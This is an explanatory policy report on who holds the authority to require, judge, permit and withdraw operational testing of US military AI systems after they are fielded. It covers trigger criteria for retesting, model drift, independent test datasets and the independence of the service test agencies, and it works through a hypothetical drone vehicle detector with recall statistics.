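# Who holds evaluation authority over military AI after fielding

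## What is evaluation authority, and why does it become unclear after fielding?

In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a new system under realistic conditions, and testers who had no part in building it judge whether it works. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) runs these tests on major weapons before buying them in quantity, and on many software systems before deploying them fully. Evaluation authority consists of four powers: to require a test, judge the result, permit use, and withdraw permission.

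For a missile or a truck, officials exercise those powers around a single decision to start full production. A system containing artificial intelligence (AI) keeps changing after that decision as its developers replace the model, and the conditions in which troops use it change too. The old test result then applies to software that units no longer run or conditions they no longer face, so someone has to decide whether the system is still good enough. American law and Pentagon policy are fairly clear about who decides before fielding, which means handing a system to military units for real use, but much less clear about who decides afterwards.

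This already applies to a lot of the department's AI. Its officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Maven, a flagship project, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, which helps commands locate things and points analysts to unusual activity. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used the commercial language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

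### Who handles a system, in order

The program manager runs a system's development, budget and upkeep with a staff called the program office. The decision authority, an acquisition official above the program manager, approves production, fielding and major changes. Each military department has a service test agency, separate from its program offices, that runs the operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Director) is a Senate-confirmed official who approves the operational test plans of programs on an oversight list and reports on those programs to the Secretary and Congress. The combatant command, a joint command that directs forces for a region or function, uses the systems the services supply.

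Operational testers are deliberately kept separate from developers and users. According to the National Academies, after Congress passed a law in 1971 requiring reports on operational test results, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign operational testing to field commands independent of both groups. Congress added the Director in 1983. Independence from users gets less attention than independence from developers, but it matters a good deal once a system is in the field, because users are then the people who see it work or fail every day.

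The Pentagon's newer AI office, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, is outside this sequence. It sets AI policy and issues guidance on how to test AI, but the service test agencies still run the operational tests.

The decision authority is changing faster than any of the other posts. In its November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Department of Defense set out to give Portfolio Acquisition Executives the authority to direct program outcomes, move money and quickly adjust system features. Congress then put the new title into law, according to Aerospace America's *An AIAA Perspective on the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, and the U.S. Air Force gave that title to its own acquisition executives in July 2026. The department is also looking for ways to pass program decisions down to the services and these executives, according to GovWin's trade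 analysis *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. If it does, the official who can order a change to a system may often also be the one who approves the changed system for use.

### What initial operational testing certifies

Initial operational testing is the independent test of a production-representative system, with ordinary users under realistic conditions, before full production or deployment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the current rules. The department had not amended them by April 2026, judging by the latest entries in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

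For a program on the oversight list, the Director first approves the test plan. The service test agency then has trained operators carry out whole missions using the system with the other equipment it depends on, against the threats it would face in combat, including cyberattacks. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would help run or maintain the system in real operations. Afterwards, the test agency and the Director's staff analyze the data separately, and each writes a report. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which governs the military, an assessment of a major weapon based only on computer modeling or program documents does not satisfy the requirement for an initial operational test.

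Testers make a finding on each of several qualities. A system is *effective* to the degree that a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions. It is *suitable* to the degree that forces can keep it working in the field, which includes reliability, safety, training and the human interface. It is *survivable* if the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Weapons also need a finding on lethality. "Fit for use" is shorthand for a favorable set of findings about a unit using the system in particular conditions. A model could stay just as accurate and still stop being effective in this sense, for instance because its operators had stopped checking its output.

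### Why the test assumes a fixed system

Under Title 10, the Director gives an opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the "items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The department usually buys far more items than it tests, so it needs a reason to apply that opinion to the untested ones. For hardware, the reason is that they come from the same production line as the tested items.

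The Department of Defense first orders a small batch, called low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code, one purpose of the batch is to supply articles for the operational test, and another is to let the factory build up toward full-rate production once testing succeeds. In its 2024 instruction, the department requires that the test articles be made with the same parts, tools and manufacturing processes as the later ones. If a major change in manufacturing might affect performance, the decision authority, the testers and the Director must all be told. The finding on missile number 4 applies to missile number 400 because the two are as nearly identical as the factory can make them.

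The main test comes before full-rate production because that is the big financial commitment, and a defect costs far less to fix before it than after. Weapons programs also moved slowly enough that one large test near the end seemed reasonable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) put the average expected time to deliver a first capability at about 12 years across 79 major programs. GAO criticizes this slow, linear approach and notes that testing at the end helps troops understand a weapon's limits but does little to speed its development.

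Test results from a fixed configuration are less reliable for AI than for conventional systems, even before anyone updates the system. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, attributes this to the difficulty of interpolating between test results. Nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, so testers of conventional systems describe the limits within which the system performs, measure some points inside them, and interpolate between those points. With machine learning, a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and testers have no underlying theory for judging when interpolation is safe. The office calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and wants assessment to continue after fielding.

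Older weapons also changed after fielding. Services upgrade aircraft and radars for decades, and they use follow-on operational testing to evaluate a fielded system when the system, its mission, its surroundings or the threat has changed. The department wants this testing to be "more dynamic" for systems with AI. Programs on the Pentagon's software route must already deliver new capability at least once a year, so a series of releases replaces the single decision. But when a new model arrives every month, testers mostly lack the time to plan that they have when a radar is upgraded every few years.

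### How the four powers come apart

Consider a major weapon just before full production:

- **Requiring a test.** The law settles this. Nobody has to argue for the initial test.
- **Judging the result.** The service test agency and the Director both do so.
- **Permitting use.** The decision authority approves full production, but only after the Secretary and the congressional defense committees have the Director's report.
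- **Withdrawing permission.** This hardly comes up. Few if any units rely on the weapon yet, and the decision authority can simply decline to go ahead.

Different people hold the powers even at this point, and the law requires the decision authority to wait for the Director's report but does not require the report to be favorable. The purchase ties the powers together because it involves one configuration and one decision, and the last step cannot lawfully happen until the earlier ones have. The powers are not always tied together this way, since Title 10 also provides for cases in which the department starts operational use before the final production decision. Still, anyone who wants to know whether the weapon passed and who approved it knows where to look.

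After fielding, no such purchase is pending, and the powers are divided among different offices. The program manager, in coordination with the testers, develops the trigger criteria, the written conditions under which a fielded system must be evaluated again. The test agency can still judge the system, and so can the Director if the program is on the oversight list, but the program office and the units in the field now hold much of the evidence. Permission is also divided. The decision authority approves major changes, a cybersecurity official grants the authorization to operate that lets software run on a military network, and a combatant command has its own say over how its staff use the result. Withdrawing a system caused almost no disruption before production, but it can now take away a tool in the middle of an operation, and the official who approved fielding may not be the one who can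 withdraw it.

These people don't have to act in sequence. A new version can be released while the test agency is still analyzing the previous one, and a command can put a model to a new use without any acquisition official making a decision.

Recent policy has not settled who holds evaluation authority after fielding. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, 2026, made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry, who argue for more investment in evaluation, correctly note that the memorandum neither identified the office responsible for assurance nor directed money to the work. According to GAO, a November 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements.

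### Update and drift

The Director's office addresses AI specifically in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual gives "intentional model updates or model drift" as examples of what can change a system's performance after fielding.

An update is a deliberate change to the model. Suppose a squadron uses a model that predicts which helicopter engines will fail. The developer retrains it on records from a new type of engine, and the new version predicts failures in that engine well but misses more failures in the old one than before. Retraining can change a model's behavior unexpectedly even without new data because, as the manual warns, several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. Compressing a model to fit smaller hardware can also change its behavior.

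Drift is a change in a model's performance that occurs because the data in use differ from the data in training or testing. Suppose the same squadron moves from a mild climate to a desert. Dust wears the engines in ways the training records didn't cover, so the model's predictions get worse even though nobody has changed its code.

Whoever has the authority to release an update could in principle hold it back for a test, but drift happens without anyone's decision and on no set date. People learn of it only if they keep measuring, and to measure a model's errors they need to know the right answers, which may be hard to get in a war. The Department of Defense therefore requires a plan for monitoring the fielded system and tells testers to enable "timely detection of data drift."

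The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures mature. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models have made the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete, and contrast these models with older, narrow AI that does one task and stays fixed. They overstate the difference, because narrow models also get updates, and even a fixed model's performance would drift when its surroundings changed.

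### An invented example: the vehicle detector

In a hypothetical example, a company supplies the Pentagon with a model that draws a box around each vehicle it detects in drone imagery, and an analyst looks at the boxes. The model's task resembles the object detection that GAO describes in Maven.

During initial operational testing, the service test agency runs the model on test data held out from the developer, which Pentagon policy calls the independent test dataset. This dataset must not share any examples with the data the developer used, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples. The images in this test contain 500 vehicles, and the model finds 450 of them.

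The usual measure for this is recall, the share of the real cases that a model finds:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 450 ÷ (450 + 50) = 0.90

Recall does not count false alarms, such as a box around a shed. False alarms lower a second measure, precision, which is the share of the model's boxes that contain a vehicle.

The decision authority approves the system, and two combatant commands begin to use it, each in its own region. The company delivers an updated version of the model every month.

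## Who decides that a changed model must be tested again?

The decision is mostly the program manager's. Under Department of Defense rules issued in December 2024, the manager writes the criteria that trigger a new test, budgets for the tests and keeps the data that would show when one is due. The service test agency helps with the criteria, and a more senior official approves the overall test plan. But the rules don't require a new operational test each time a model changes, so much depends on the criteria the manager writes and how much measurement the program pays for.

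### What the program manager must write

Paragraph 3.7.a(14) of Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 requires the manager to develop a process, metrics and trigger criteria for evaluating drift and degradation for as long as the system is in use. The manager must coordinate with the testers, but the paragraph does not require their agreement. Its two examples of a trigger are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, including a new mission. The criteria should be "clear and quantifiable" so that the department can manage its test resources and still understand how well the system works.

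For the vehicle detector, the manager could require retesting every 12 months (a calendar trigger), when the detector goes to a new theater (an event trigger), or if recall falls below 0.85 (a performance trigger). Dates and theaters are easy to check. A performance trigger addresses the problem more directly, but it works only if someone measures recall in the field. The department's examples don't include the arrival of a new model version, though a manager is free to add it.

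Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's AI manual, adds two plans. In the sustainment plan, the manager should set out how the program will maintain the system after deployment, including the criteria that will trigger operational testing and reporting. The manager must also consider whether the program can build data pipelines to update the model as missions change. The system monitoring plan covers how the program will identify changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing.

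The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires the Director or the decision authority to approve the program's test plan, which includes the monitoring plan. The AI manual puts the trigger criteria in the sustainment plan, which it does not require anyone outside the program office to approve. It is also unclear from the AI manual whether the manager must write the criteria before deployment or may do so afterwards. The timing matters because before deployment the decision authority can still refuse to field the system until the criteria are good enough.

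Neither the instruction nor the AI manual names an official who declares that a trigger applies, and neither sets a deadline for the test that should follow. The manager must develop a "process" as well as criteria, so a careful manager could use that process to specify both the official and the deadline.

Testers' plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and which tests and regression checks go with that training. Regression checks rerun old tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The AI manual also tells testers to support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version. These duties are about as close as the rules come to linking an update directly to a test. The manual's requirements do not cover generative AI, although the instruction's do.

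### Whether the rules are still current

By the summer of 2026 the Department of War had not amended or replaced either document. Its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, had entries up to August 28, 2026, and still showed Instruction 5000.98 with its original date and no changes. The department's list of manuals, with entries up to July 10, showed the same for the AI manual. A newer instruction also directs testing under Instruction 5000.98, which is another sign that 5000.98 remains in force.

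The rules around these documents have changed, though. The department replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and amended its instruction on acquisition pathways in April, according to DAU's change log. The 2024 manual on test plans still tells major programs to include requirements from the old process.

The rules also take time to reach systems already in use. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page of answers from the Director's office (DOT&E), says they are not retroactive and apply to new programs and to older ones that update their test plans. The new trigger criteria might therefore not apply to a detector fielded in 2023 until its program next updates its test plan.

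### What follow-on operational testing is for

When a trigger applies, the natural response for most programs is follow-on operational testing. In paragraph 3.3 of the instruction, the Department of Defense lists the changes that can call for it, and each has an equivalent for the vehicle detector:

- **A modification:** the company delivers a new version of the model.
- **Observed degradation:** analysts notice that it is missing more trucks.
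- **A new environment:** the drones move from farmland to desert.
- **A new mission:** a command starts using the boxes to pick targets, when it had previously used them to count traffic.
- **A new threat or target:** the enemy begins to cover its vehicles with patterned netting.

Follow-on testing can also confirm that developers have fixed the problems that an earlier test found.

The Department of Defense wants "more dynamic" testing of AI and other software-heavy systems because it expects them to keep evolving. It does not define the phrase or say how often to test. In its AI manual, the department adds that testing must keep pace with the model's development, and tells testers to automate as much as possible.

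The most plausible way to do this with the detector would be to run automated checks on every monthly version and hold a full test, with drones and analysts, much less often. The automated checks could detect that the latest version finds fewer trucks in stored images than the one before, but not that analysts had stopped looking at the parts of an image where the model drew no boxes.

The department is stricter about whether upgraded systems can still exchange data with each other than about operational testing. The instruction requires a program to get an interoperability certification before it fields an upgrade, but has no equally general rule requiring an operational test first.

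### Which programs it leaves out

Programs buy systems through one of several acquisition pathways, each with its own rules. The instruction lists two of them, urgent capability acquisition and the middle tier of acquisition, as notable exceptions to follow-on operational testing.

The urgent pathway is for capabilities that the department can field in less than two years to meet a pressing need. The program manager must schedule a post-deployment assessment, which informs a later decision about the system's future, and must collect feedback from users and plan how to correct deficiencies. For programs on the oversight list, the Director approves the plans for the post-deployment tests. This process works reasonably well for a radio that a unit will use for a year and then keep or discard, but less well for the detector, because its model could change several times after the assessment.

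The middle tier is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, and its main operational test is an operational demonstration. If the program will then move to another pathway, the demonstration supports only a preliminary evaluation. If the system will go straight into long-term use, testers must plan and run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. The program may also need more demonstrations before it expands fielding. So a middle-tier system can get a serious test at the start, but the instruction doesn't provide for follow-on tests while the program stays on that pathway.

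This fits awkwardly with the AI manual, which applies to every pathway. The manual requires the manager of an urgent AI program to write criteria that will trigger operational testing after fielding, but the instruction treats the usual form of that testing as inapplicable. The manager could probably get around this by calling for an operational assessment, a lighter test that the instruction allows on any pathway. But neither document makes this option explicit, and a new AI tool for a war already under way is the kind of thing officials would want to buy through the urgent pathway.

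### What the software pathway requires after the first release

A program that buys only software, like the detector's, might well use the software pathway. Such programs must deliver at least once a year, and the department encourages them to deliver more often. The test plan must cover releases after the first, and the test agency coordinates the planning, conduct and reporting of their tests.

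The test agency's staff also take part in the software pipeline, the largely automated chain of steps that builds and checks each version. For every increment, including those that nobody intends to deploy, they observe the testing, identify data they can use for an operational evaluation, and look for gaps that later tests should fill. They also monitor the deployment of new versions. But the Department of Defense asks for this pipeline work only "as resources allow." The section on this pathway doesn't require a test with ordinary users for every later release or give the test agency the power to block a release.

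The test agency does get one important choice. When a program delivers a minimum viable capability release, the department's term for a set of features good enough for operational use, the agency decides how critical those features are to the mission. That determines whether the release gets an initial operational test or only an operational assessment, and the Director must approve the choice between them for programs on the oversight list. But the department also states in the same instruction that an assessment cannot replace an initial operational test on the software pathway, which is hard to reconcile with giving the agency this choice.

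### How the wording of a trigger decides the outcome

Suppose the detector's program manager and the test agency have agreed on a floor of 0.85 for recall. One of the two commands then starts flying its drones in a new theater. Analysts there search a sample of images by hand and label 200 vehicles, of which the model had found 164:

recall = 164 ÷ 200 = 0.82

This is below the floor, and well below the 0.90 from the initial test. But a different sample of 200 vehicles would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual approximation is:

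*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here the margin is about 0.053, so the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.87. The true recall in this theater could easily be 0.80, which is too low, or 0.86, which is acceptable.

Whether the program has to retest depends on how the manager worded the trigger. A *point rule* requires a retest if the measured recall is below 0.85, as it is here. An *interval rule* requires a retest only if the whole interval is below 0.85. The top of this interval is 0.87, so the interval rule does not require a retest.

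Suppose the analysts label 800 vehicles and the model has found 656 of them, the same rate as before. The margin shrinks to about 0.027 and the top of the interval falls to 0.847, just under the floor. Both rules now trigger a retest, although the model is no better or worse.

| | 200 labelled vehicles | 800 labelled vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles found | 164 | 656 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.82 |
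| 95% interval | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.85 (top end 0.847) |
| Point rule | Retest | Retest |
| Interval rule | No retest | Retest |

A manager could defend either rule. If the model's true recall were 0.86, slightly above the floor, the point rule would trigger a retest in about 30% of samples of 200, and the program would pay for tests it didn't need. The interval rule avoids most of these false alarms but misses many real problems. If the true recall were 0.82, the interval rule would trigger a retest in only about one in six samples of 200 vehicles, and in only about three in five samples of 800.

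The manager could also reverse the burden of proof and require a retest unless the whole interval is above the floor. A small sample would then make a test more likely. A model that found 90 of 100 vehicles would have to be retested, because its interval would start at about 0.84, below the floor. A manager who wants to avoid a test would have a reason to pay for more labels, rather than fewer as under the interval rule.

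### Who pays for the labels

Labels cost money and take analysts' time, and halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. Ordinary use of the detector doesn't produce all the labels needed. An analyst who looks only at the model's boxes will notice one wrongly drawn around a shed, which helps to measure precision. To measure recall, somebody has to search whole images for vehicles the model missed.

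The program also has to decide which results to combine. Suppose analysts at the other command, where nothing has changed, label 800 vehicles and the model found 720 of them. Across both theaters, the model found 884 of 1,000, a recall of 0.88. Combining the results hides the problem in the new theater, so neither the point rule nor the interval rule triggers a retest.

Combining results over time is no easier, because collecting 800 labels at 200 a month takes four months, and the result would describe a mixture of four versions of the model. The real uncertainty is also larger than the formula gives, because it is calculated for independent cases, and 20 trucks in one convoy under the same clouds are closer to one case than to 20.

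The Department of Defense's manual on test plans requires some of these details. A plan must describe the sample size of each test event and, where appropriate, its confidence and its power, which is the chance that it detects a real effect. But a monthly check used to decide whether to hold a test may not count as a test event, so a plan could describe the test carefully and leave the check vague.

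Whoever writes the rule for retesting and pays for the labelled data holds much of the authority to require a test, whatever the formal division of powers. Under the 2024 rules, that is mostly the program manager, who leads the work on the criteria, funds the testing that the program has identified, and ensures that the budget and schedule allow for it.

### Why leave this to the program manager?

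The program office usually knows the most about what has changed. It deals with the company and has to secure the testers' access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The program manager also keeps the record of the system's deficiencies. An outside official deciding whether version 7 was different enough from version 6 to need a test would have to get much of the evidence from the program office.

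Another argument for letting the manager decide is the budget. Money for a retest could otherwise go toward fixing the model or labelling more images. The manager has to weigh those options, while someone who could order tests without paying for them might order too many.

Speed may be the best argument for trigger criteria. A program normally has to submit its test plan for approval at least 30 days before the decision that the plan supports, unless the parties agree on a different schedule. If each update of the detector needed its own approval on that timetable, the next version would arrive before anyone had approved the test of the last one. Trigger criteria avoid this delay because people argue about the rule once, in advance, and then apply it quickly.

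But the manager also answers to the decision authority for the program's cost, schedule and performance. A retest costs money, may delay the next release, and may end in an unfavorable finding. These pressures can influence even an honest manager. The interval rule is statistically defensible, and collecting only 200 labels a month is a reasonable way to save money, but together they would miss most shortfalls of the size in the example.

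### How well the safeguards work

The rules require the manager to set up a test team that includes the test agency, users, and experts in fields such as AI and statistics, plus someone from the Director's office if the program is on the oversight list. This team advises on how to monitor and test the AI over its lifetime. A statistician on the team could point out that the interval rule needs more than 200 vehicles. The team has the most influence before the budget and the contract fix how much data the program can afford. GAO has recommended that the department revise its policies to require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies, iterative testing and continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in that report, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

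Approving the test plan gives outsiders more power than giving advice does, because operational testing cannot begin until the Director or the decision authority has approved the plan, including its projected funding. An approver who reads the monitoring plan closely could refuse to sign until the manager budgets for 800 labels or promises to report each theater separately. The rules don't require either, so the approver would have to ask for them.

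The held-out test data is another safeguard, because it keeps the company from tuning an update just to pass. Using the company's own test results costs less than labeling new data, but according to DOT&E, evaluators may use those results for an operational assessment only if DOT&E has validated them as representative. DOT&E notes that contractor testing often doesn't reflect operational conditions.

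The Director's office has also said that it may keep AI programs on the oversight list until the process for testing updates has been shown to work. That would keep someone outside the acquisition chain involved while the detector was updated each month. If the detector were not on the list, the decision authority, who is the program manager's superior, would approve its test plan. That person would have to check whether 200 labels a month were enough while also considering the program's cost and schedule.

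## How independent are the service test agencies once testing never stops?

The service test agencies stay outside the program office's chain of command after fielding, but they depend on the program to pay for their tests and on the developer for much of their data. They also increasingly work alongside the teams whose products they judge. The agencies can still produce independent findings if they keep some data that the developer has never seen and reach their conclusions separately. The rules provide for both, but less firmly for a system that changes every month than for one that gets a single big test.

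### The five agencies

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 defines a service test agency as an independent organization that reports directly to the service chief, the senior officer of a military service. The first four organizations in the table are service test agencies. The fifth certifies that systems can exchange data and belongs to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs shared military networks.

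| Agency | What it tests | Whom it reports to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) | Army systems | Vice chief of staff of the Army |
| Operational Test and Evaluation Force | Navy systems and Marine Corps aviation | Chief of Naval Operations |
| Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center | Air Force systems | Chief of staff of the Air Force |
| Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity | Other Marine Corps systems | Commandant of the Marine Corps |
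| Joint Interoperability Test Command | Data exchange between services and agencies | Defense Information Systems Agency |

The Army's arrangement differs slightly from the definition. Christopher Nelson, an ATEC officer, told a conference that the command reports to the vice chief, according to AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. The vice chief is still far above any program manager.

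The Joint Interoperability Test Command can block an upgrade, but only over interoperability. If a system exchanges data with an organization outside its own service or agency, the program needs the command's interoperability certification before fielding the upgrade. A new version of the vehicle detector could earn that certification by sending its boxes to another service's map display in the right format, even if it missed half the trucks.

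The Army has reorganized its agency the most. In 2026 it combined the Operational Test Command and Army Evaluation Center, both part of its Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), into the Operational Evaluation Command, according to ATEC's *The United States Army Operational Evaluation Command*. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), ATEC's commander and a senior civilian in the new command, explain the reason in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*: a complex program could previously get a series of reports from both bodies, and the new command will merge them. Developers should get results sooner, but the Army loses what was in effect a second opinion.

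It is harder to tell how many people the agencies have lost. The Secretary of Defense told the military departments in 2025 to cut their civilian staff by 5% to 8%, and more than 60,000 civilians have since left the Defense Department, according to *Navy launches departmentwide organizational review that could reshape civilian workforce* (Obis, 2026). Those figures don't separate testers from other civilian staff.

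### Who commands the testers, and who pays

A tester can be independent in its chain of command, funding, data and judgment, and continuous testing affects each differently.

The chain of command changes least after fielding, and a program manager still cannot order a test agency to rewrite a finding. But the service chief isn't neutral about a system the service has bought and now relies on. A finding that the detector no longer works would embarrass the service more once two commands were using it than before anyone was.

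According to its mission statement, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) also works "in direct support of" the Army Transformation and Training Command. The Army activated that command in October 2025 to take charge of force generation, design and development. The U.S. Army's *Transformation and Training Command activated* does not list ATEC among the new command's subordinates. A unit in direct support keeps its own commander but answers another unit's requests for help. So the new command probably can't change ATEC's findings, but it can influence what ATEC tests first. That influence matters more when a limited number of testers must choose among a steady stream of updates.

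Funding protects the agencies' independence less well. They have some money of their own. The Navy's agency, for example, manages a budget line for test facilities and operations, for which the Navy requested $30.9 million in fiscal year 2026, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation Capability*. But the program manager pays for the tests of a particular system. Once the legally required initial test is over, the manager can reduce the number of later tests by budgeting for fewer, without overruling any tester.

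The Department of Defense also requires the manager to have resources available 30 days before a formal test begins. If the detector had a formal test every month, the money for testing version 8 would have to be ready at about the time testing of version 7 began. The manager would not have time to look at each version and then find the money, so they would need to fund testing as a standing cost.

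### The four kinds of dataset

Data are where the department has written its most specific protection for AI testers. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

- **Training data** are the examples from which the model learns, such as drone images with the vehicles marked. Nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
- **Validation data** come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the settings that control its training.
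- **Test data** measure the model once it has finished learning. Developers and testers share them, so that both can score the model in the same way.
- **Independent test data** also measure the finished model, but testers do not share them with the developer. They may be real or synthetic. They must represent real operations and allow for faulty inputs.

With the shared test data, the company and the test agency could agree that version 7 of the detector has a recall of 0.93 on familiar images. The independent data would show whether the detector does nearly as well on images the company could not prepare for.

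Information is supposed to flow mostly toward the testers. Besides the training data, they should get the trained model and details of how the company trained it, under contract terms they work out with the program manager. Without the training data, they couldn't check whether an image in the held-out set had also been used to train the model.

The department uses its terms less carefully elsewhere in the manual. It tells the agencies to "withhold and reserve the test datasets" for independent testing, although it has defined test datasets as shared. It also tells them to include data "not used for training," which the shared test data would also satisfy. Only the definition of the independent dataset clearly bars the developer from seeing it, so a test plan should use that term.

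### The trusted agent

The test agencies choose the held-out data with a "trusted agent," who helps to identify, develop and maintain the test datasets. The program manager appoints this person under the instruction. Under the manual, the manager establishes the role "in conjunction with" the test organizations, which gives them a say but not clearly a veto.

Neither document specifies where the trusted agent must work, what the agent must know, or who can dismiss the agent. A manager could appoint an expert from a government laboratory or someone from the program office's own staff, and the rules don't expressly exclude a contractor.

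Having someone in this role is useful because the program office knows where the data came from and who holds the rights to them, and testers may not. But suppose the detector's agent works in the program office and helps select 500 vehicles for the held-out set. The agent then knows that the set contains a lot of snow and very little desert, and may attend the meetings where the manager and the company decide what to improve next. The agent could influence those decisions without showing anyone an image. Keeping the test agency responsible for withholding the data helps, but it doesn't prevent the agent from using this knowledge.

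It would be safer if the test agency nominated the agent and the agent stayed out of decisions about training. The rules allow this but leave it to the manager and the agency to arrange.

### How held-out data wear out

Held-out data lose some of their value each time people use the scores to choose between versions, even if the company never sees an image. Suppose the company delivers 12 monthly versions of the detector, and every one has a true recall of 0.90. Testers score each version on the same 500 vehicles. By chance, some versions will score above 0.90 and some below, with a standard deviation of:

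√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013

If the versions' mistakes are independent of each other, the best of 12 scores will on average be about 1.63 standard deviations above the true value:

0.90 + 1.63 × 0.013 ≈ 0.92

A program that keeps the best-scoring version will appear to gain two percentage points of recall when it has gained nothing. On 500 new vehicles, that version would find about 450, a recall of 0.90. Retesting it on the old 500 would not reveal the error, because the same model on the same images would normally score 0.92 again. Real versions of a model tend to miss many of the same vehicles, so the false gain would usually be smaller.

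Detailed feedback can do more damage. Testers have to tell the company what went wrong, or the company can't fix it. If they report that the detector misses trucks parked under trees, the company will train the next version on more images of trucks under trees. This improves the detector, which is much of the point of testing. But the next score on the old images will probably overstate the improvement, because the company has worked on the failures those images happened to contain. The model may have other weaknesses that the 500 vehicles never exposed.

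The images also go out of date. A set from the initial test shows the enemy's vehicles as they looked then, before anyone covered them with patterned netting.

A Department of Defense manual offers a partial remedy. Under it, testing of a model "may include" growth of the independent dataset, and test plans must describe how the data will be developed and maintained. But the manual doesn't limit how often testers may reuse the same examples, set a date for retiring them, or limit how much detail about the results the developer may receive.

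If testers added 100 newly labelled vehicles each month, the set would contain 1,700 after a year, and the original 500 would make up less than a third of it. Testers could also score each version on that month's new vehicles alone, which would avoid the problem of reuse. But with only 100 vehicles and a recall of 0.90, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06 either way, too wide to detect a small decline. They might do better to keep a large reserve unused until a major test and run monthly checks on the shared data.

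Testers and developers also want the same images. When the detector goes to a new theater, the first few hundred labelled images from there are both the best available test of its performance there and the best available training data for improving it. The same image can't be used for both, so somebody has to divide them, and the program manager is under pressure to give the company as many as possible. The trusted agent helps divide them, which is another reason why it matters who appoints the agent.

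### Working inside the development cycle

The Department of Defense tells the service test agencies to integrate their people, processes and tools into the development cycle so that problems are caught while they are still cheap to fix. The agencies can then collect data from the developer's tests and help plan joint tests.

The Army has moved far in this direction. Gaydon and Barrett describe "continuous evaluation campaigns," in which evaluators build their work into the developer's process and into exercises units had already planned. ATEC keeps a test integrator in each of the Army's six acquisition portfolios to help design these campaigns. It will use suitable data from any source, including vendors, rather than only from its own events, as in the past. Evaluators keep a running estimate of how the system is doing, brief early results within seven days of an operational event, and publish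 a full report within 60 days.

Gaydon and Barrett's main example is the SGT STOUT, an air defense vehicle. The Army identified the need in 2018, began developmental testing in 2020 and gave early versions to four units in 2022. In 2024, ATEC sent teams to the units' planned exercises to watch soldiers operate and maintain the vehicles against representative threats. Gaydon and Barrett say this approach cut the time to initial fielding to four years, when such a program would once have taken seven to 15. The example makes a good case for testing during exercises, which cost less than a separate event and also trained the soldiers, but it is weaker evidence about independence. They assert that the approach preserved the integrity of the test, but they don't compare its findings with those of outside evaluators.

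Even the faster schedule is slow for AI. If the detector changes every month, a full report that arrives after 60 days describes a version the company has already replaced twice. The seven-day briefing is more likely to affect what units use, but testers have less time to check it.

The more closely testers work with developers, the more they shape what they will later judge. Suppose an evaluator notices in March that the detector does badly on netted vehicles and suggests a way to collect better training images. The company takes the advice, and in June the same evaluator has to decide whether the resulting version is effective. An unfavorable finding would partly be a judgment against the evaluator's own suggestion, and against colleagues the evaluator has worked with for months. But if the evaluator had kept quiet in March, units would have spent those months with a worse detector.

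Nelson was a program manager before joining ATEC. According to AFCEA, Nelson recalled testers with red pens and clipboards who wrote up every fault and sent the manager away. If a system failed, soldiers might wait years for it. Nelson said that way of working was dead, but that ATEC's evaluators were still "calling balls and strikes", like a baseball umpire, at more than ten events with units, and that not all their reports were favorable.

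It is probably best to embed testers in the development team but have someone who did not advise the developer make the final judgment. The agencies could do this by assigning some of their staff to the development team and others to write the findings. The instruction doesn't require this split, and the Army's merger makes it easier for the same people to do both jobs.

### How far the rules protect judgment

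The department relies mainly on separate documents and analysis to keep the test agencies independent. For each operational test, the agency must write its own plan and report. The report goes to the service chief as well as the program manager, which makes it hard for the manager to hide an unfavorable finding.

The protection weakens when testing becomes continuous. After an integrated test, which serves the aims of both the developer and the operational testers, the agency "may" write a report but does not have to. It may also combine several events in one report, so a poor result in April could end up as one line in a September report, after several later versions have replaced the one that failed. Both options do save work, and a separate report on each of 12 monthly versions might help nobody.

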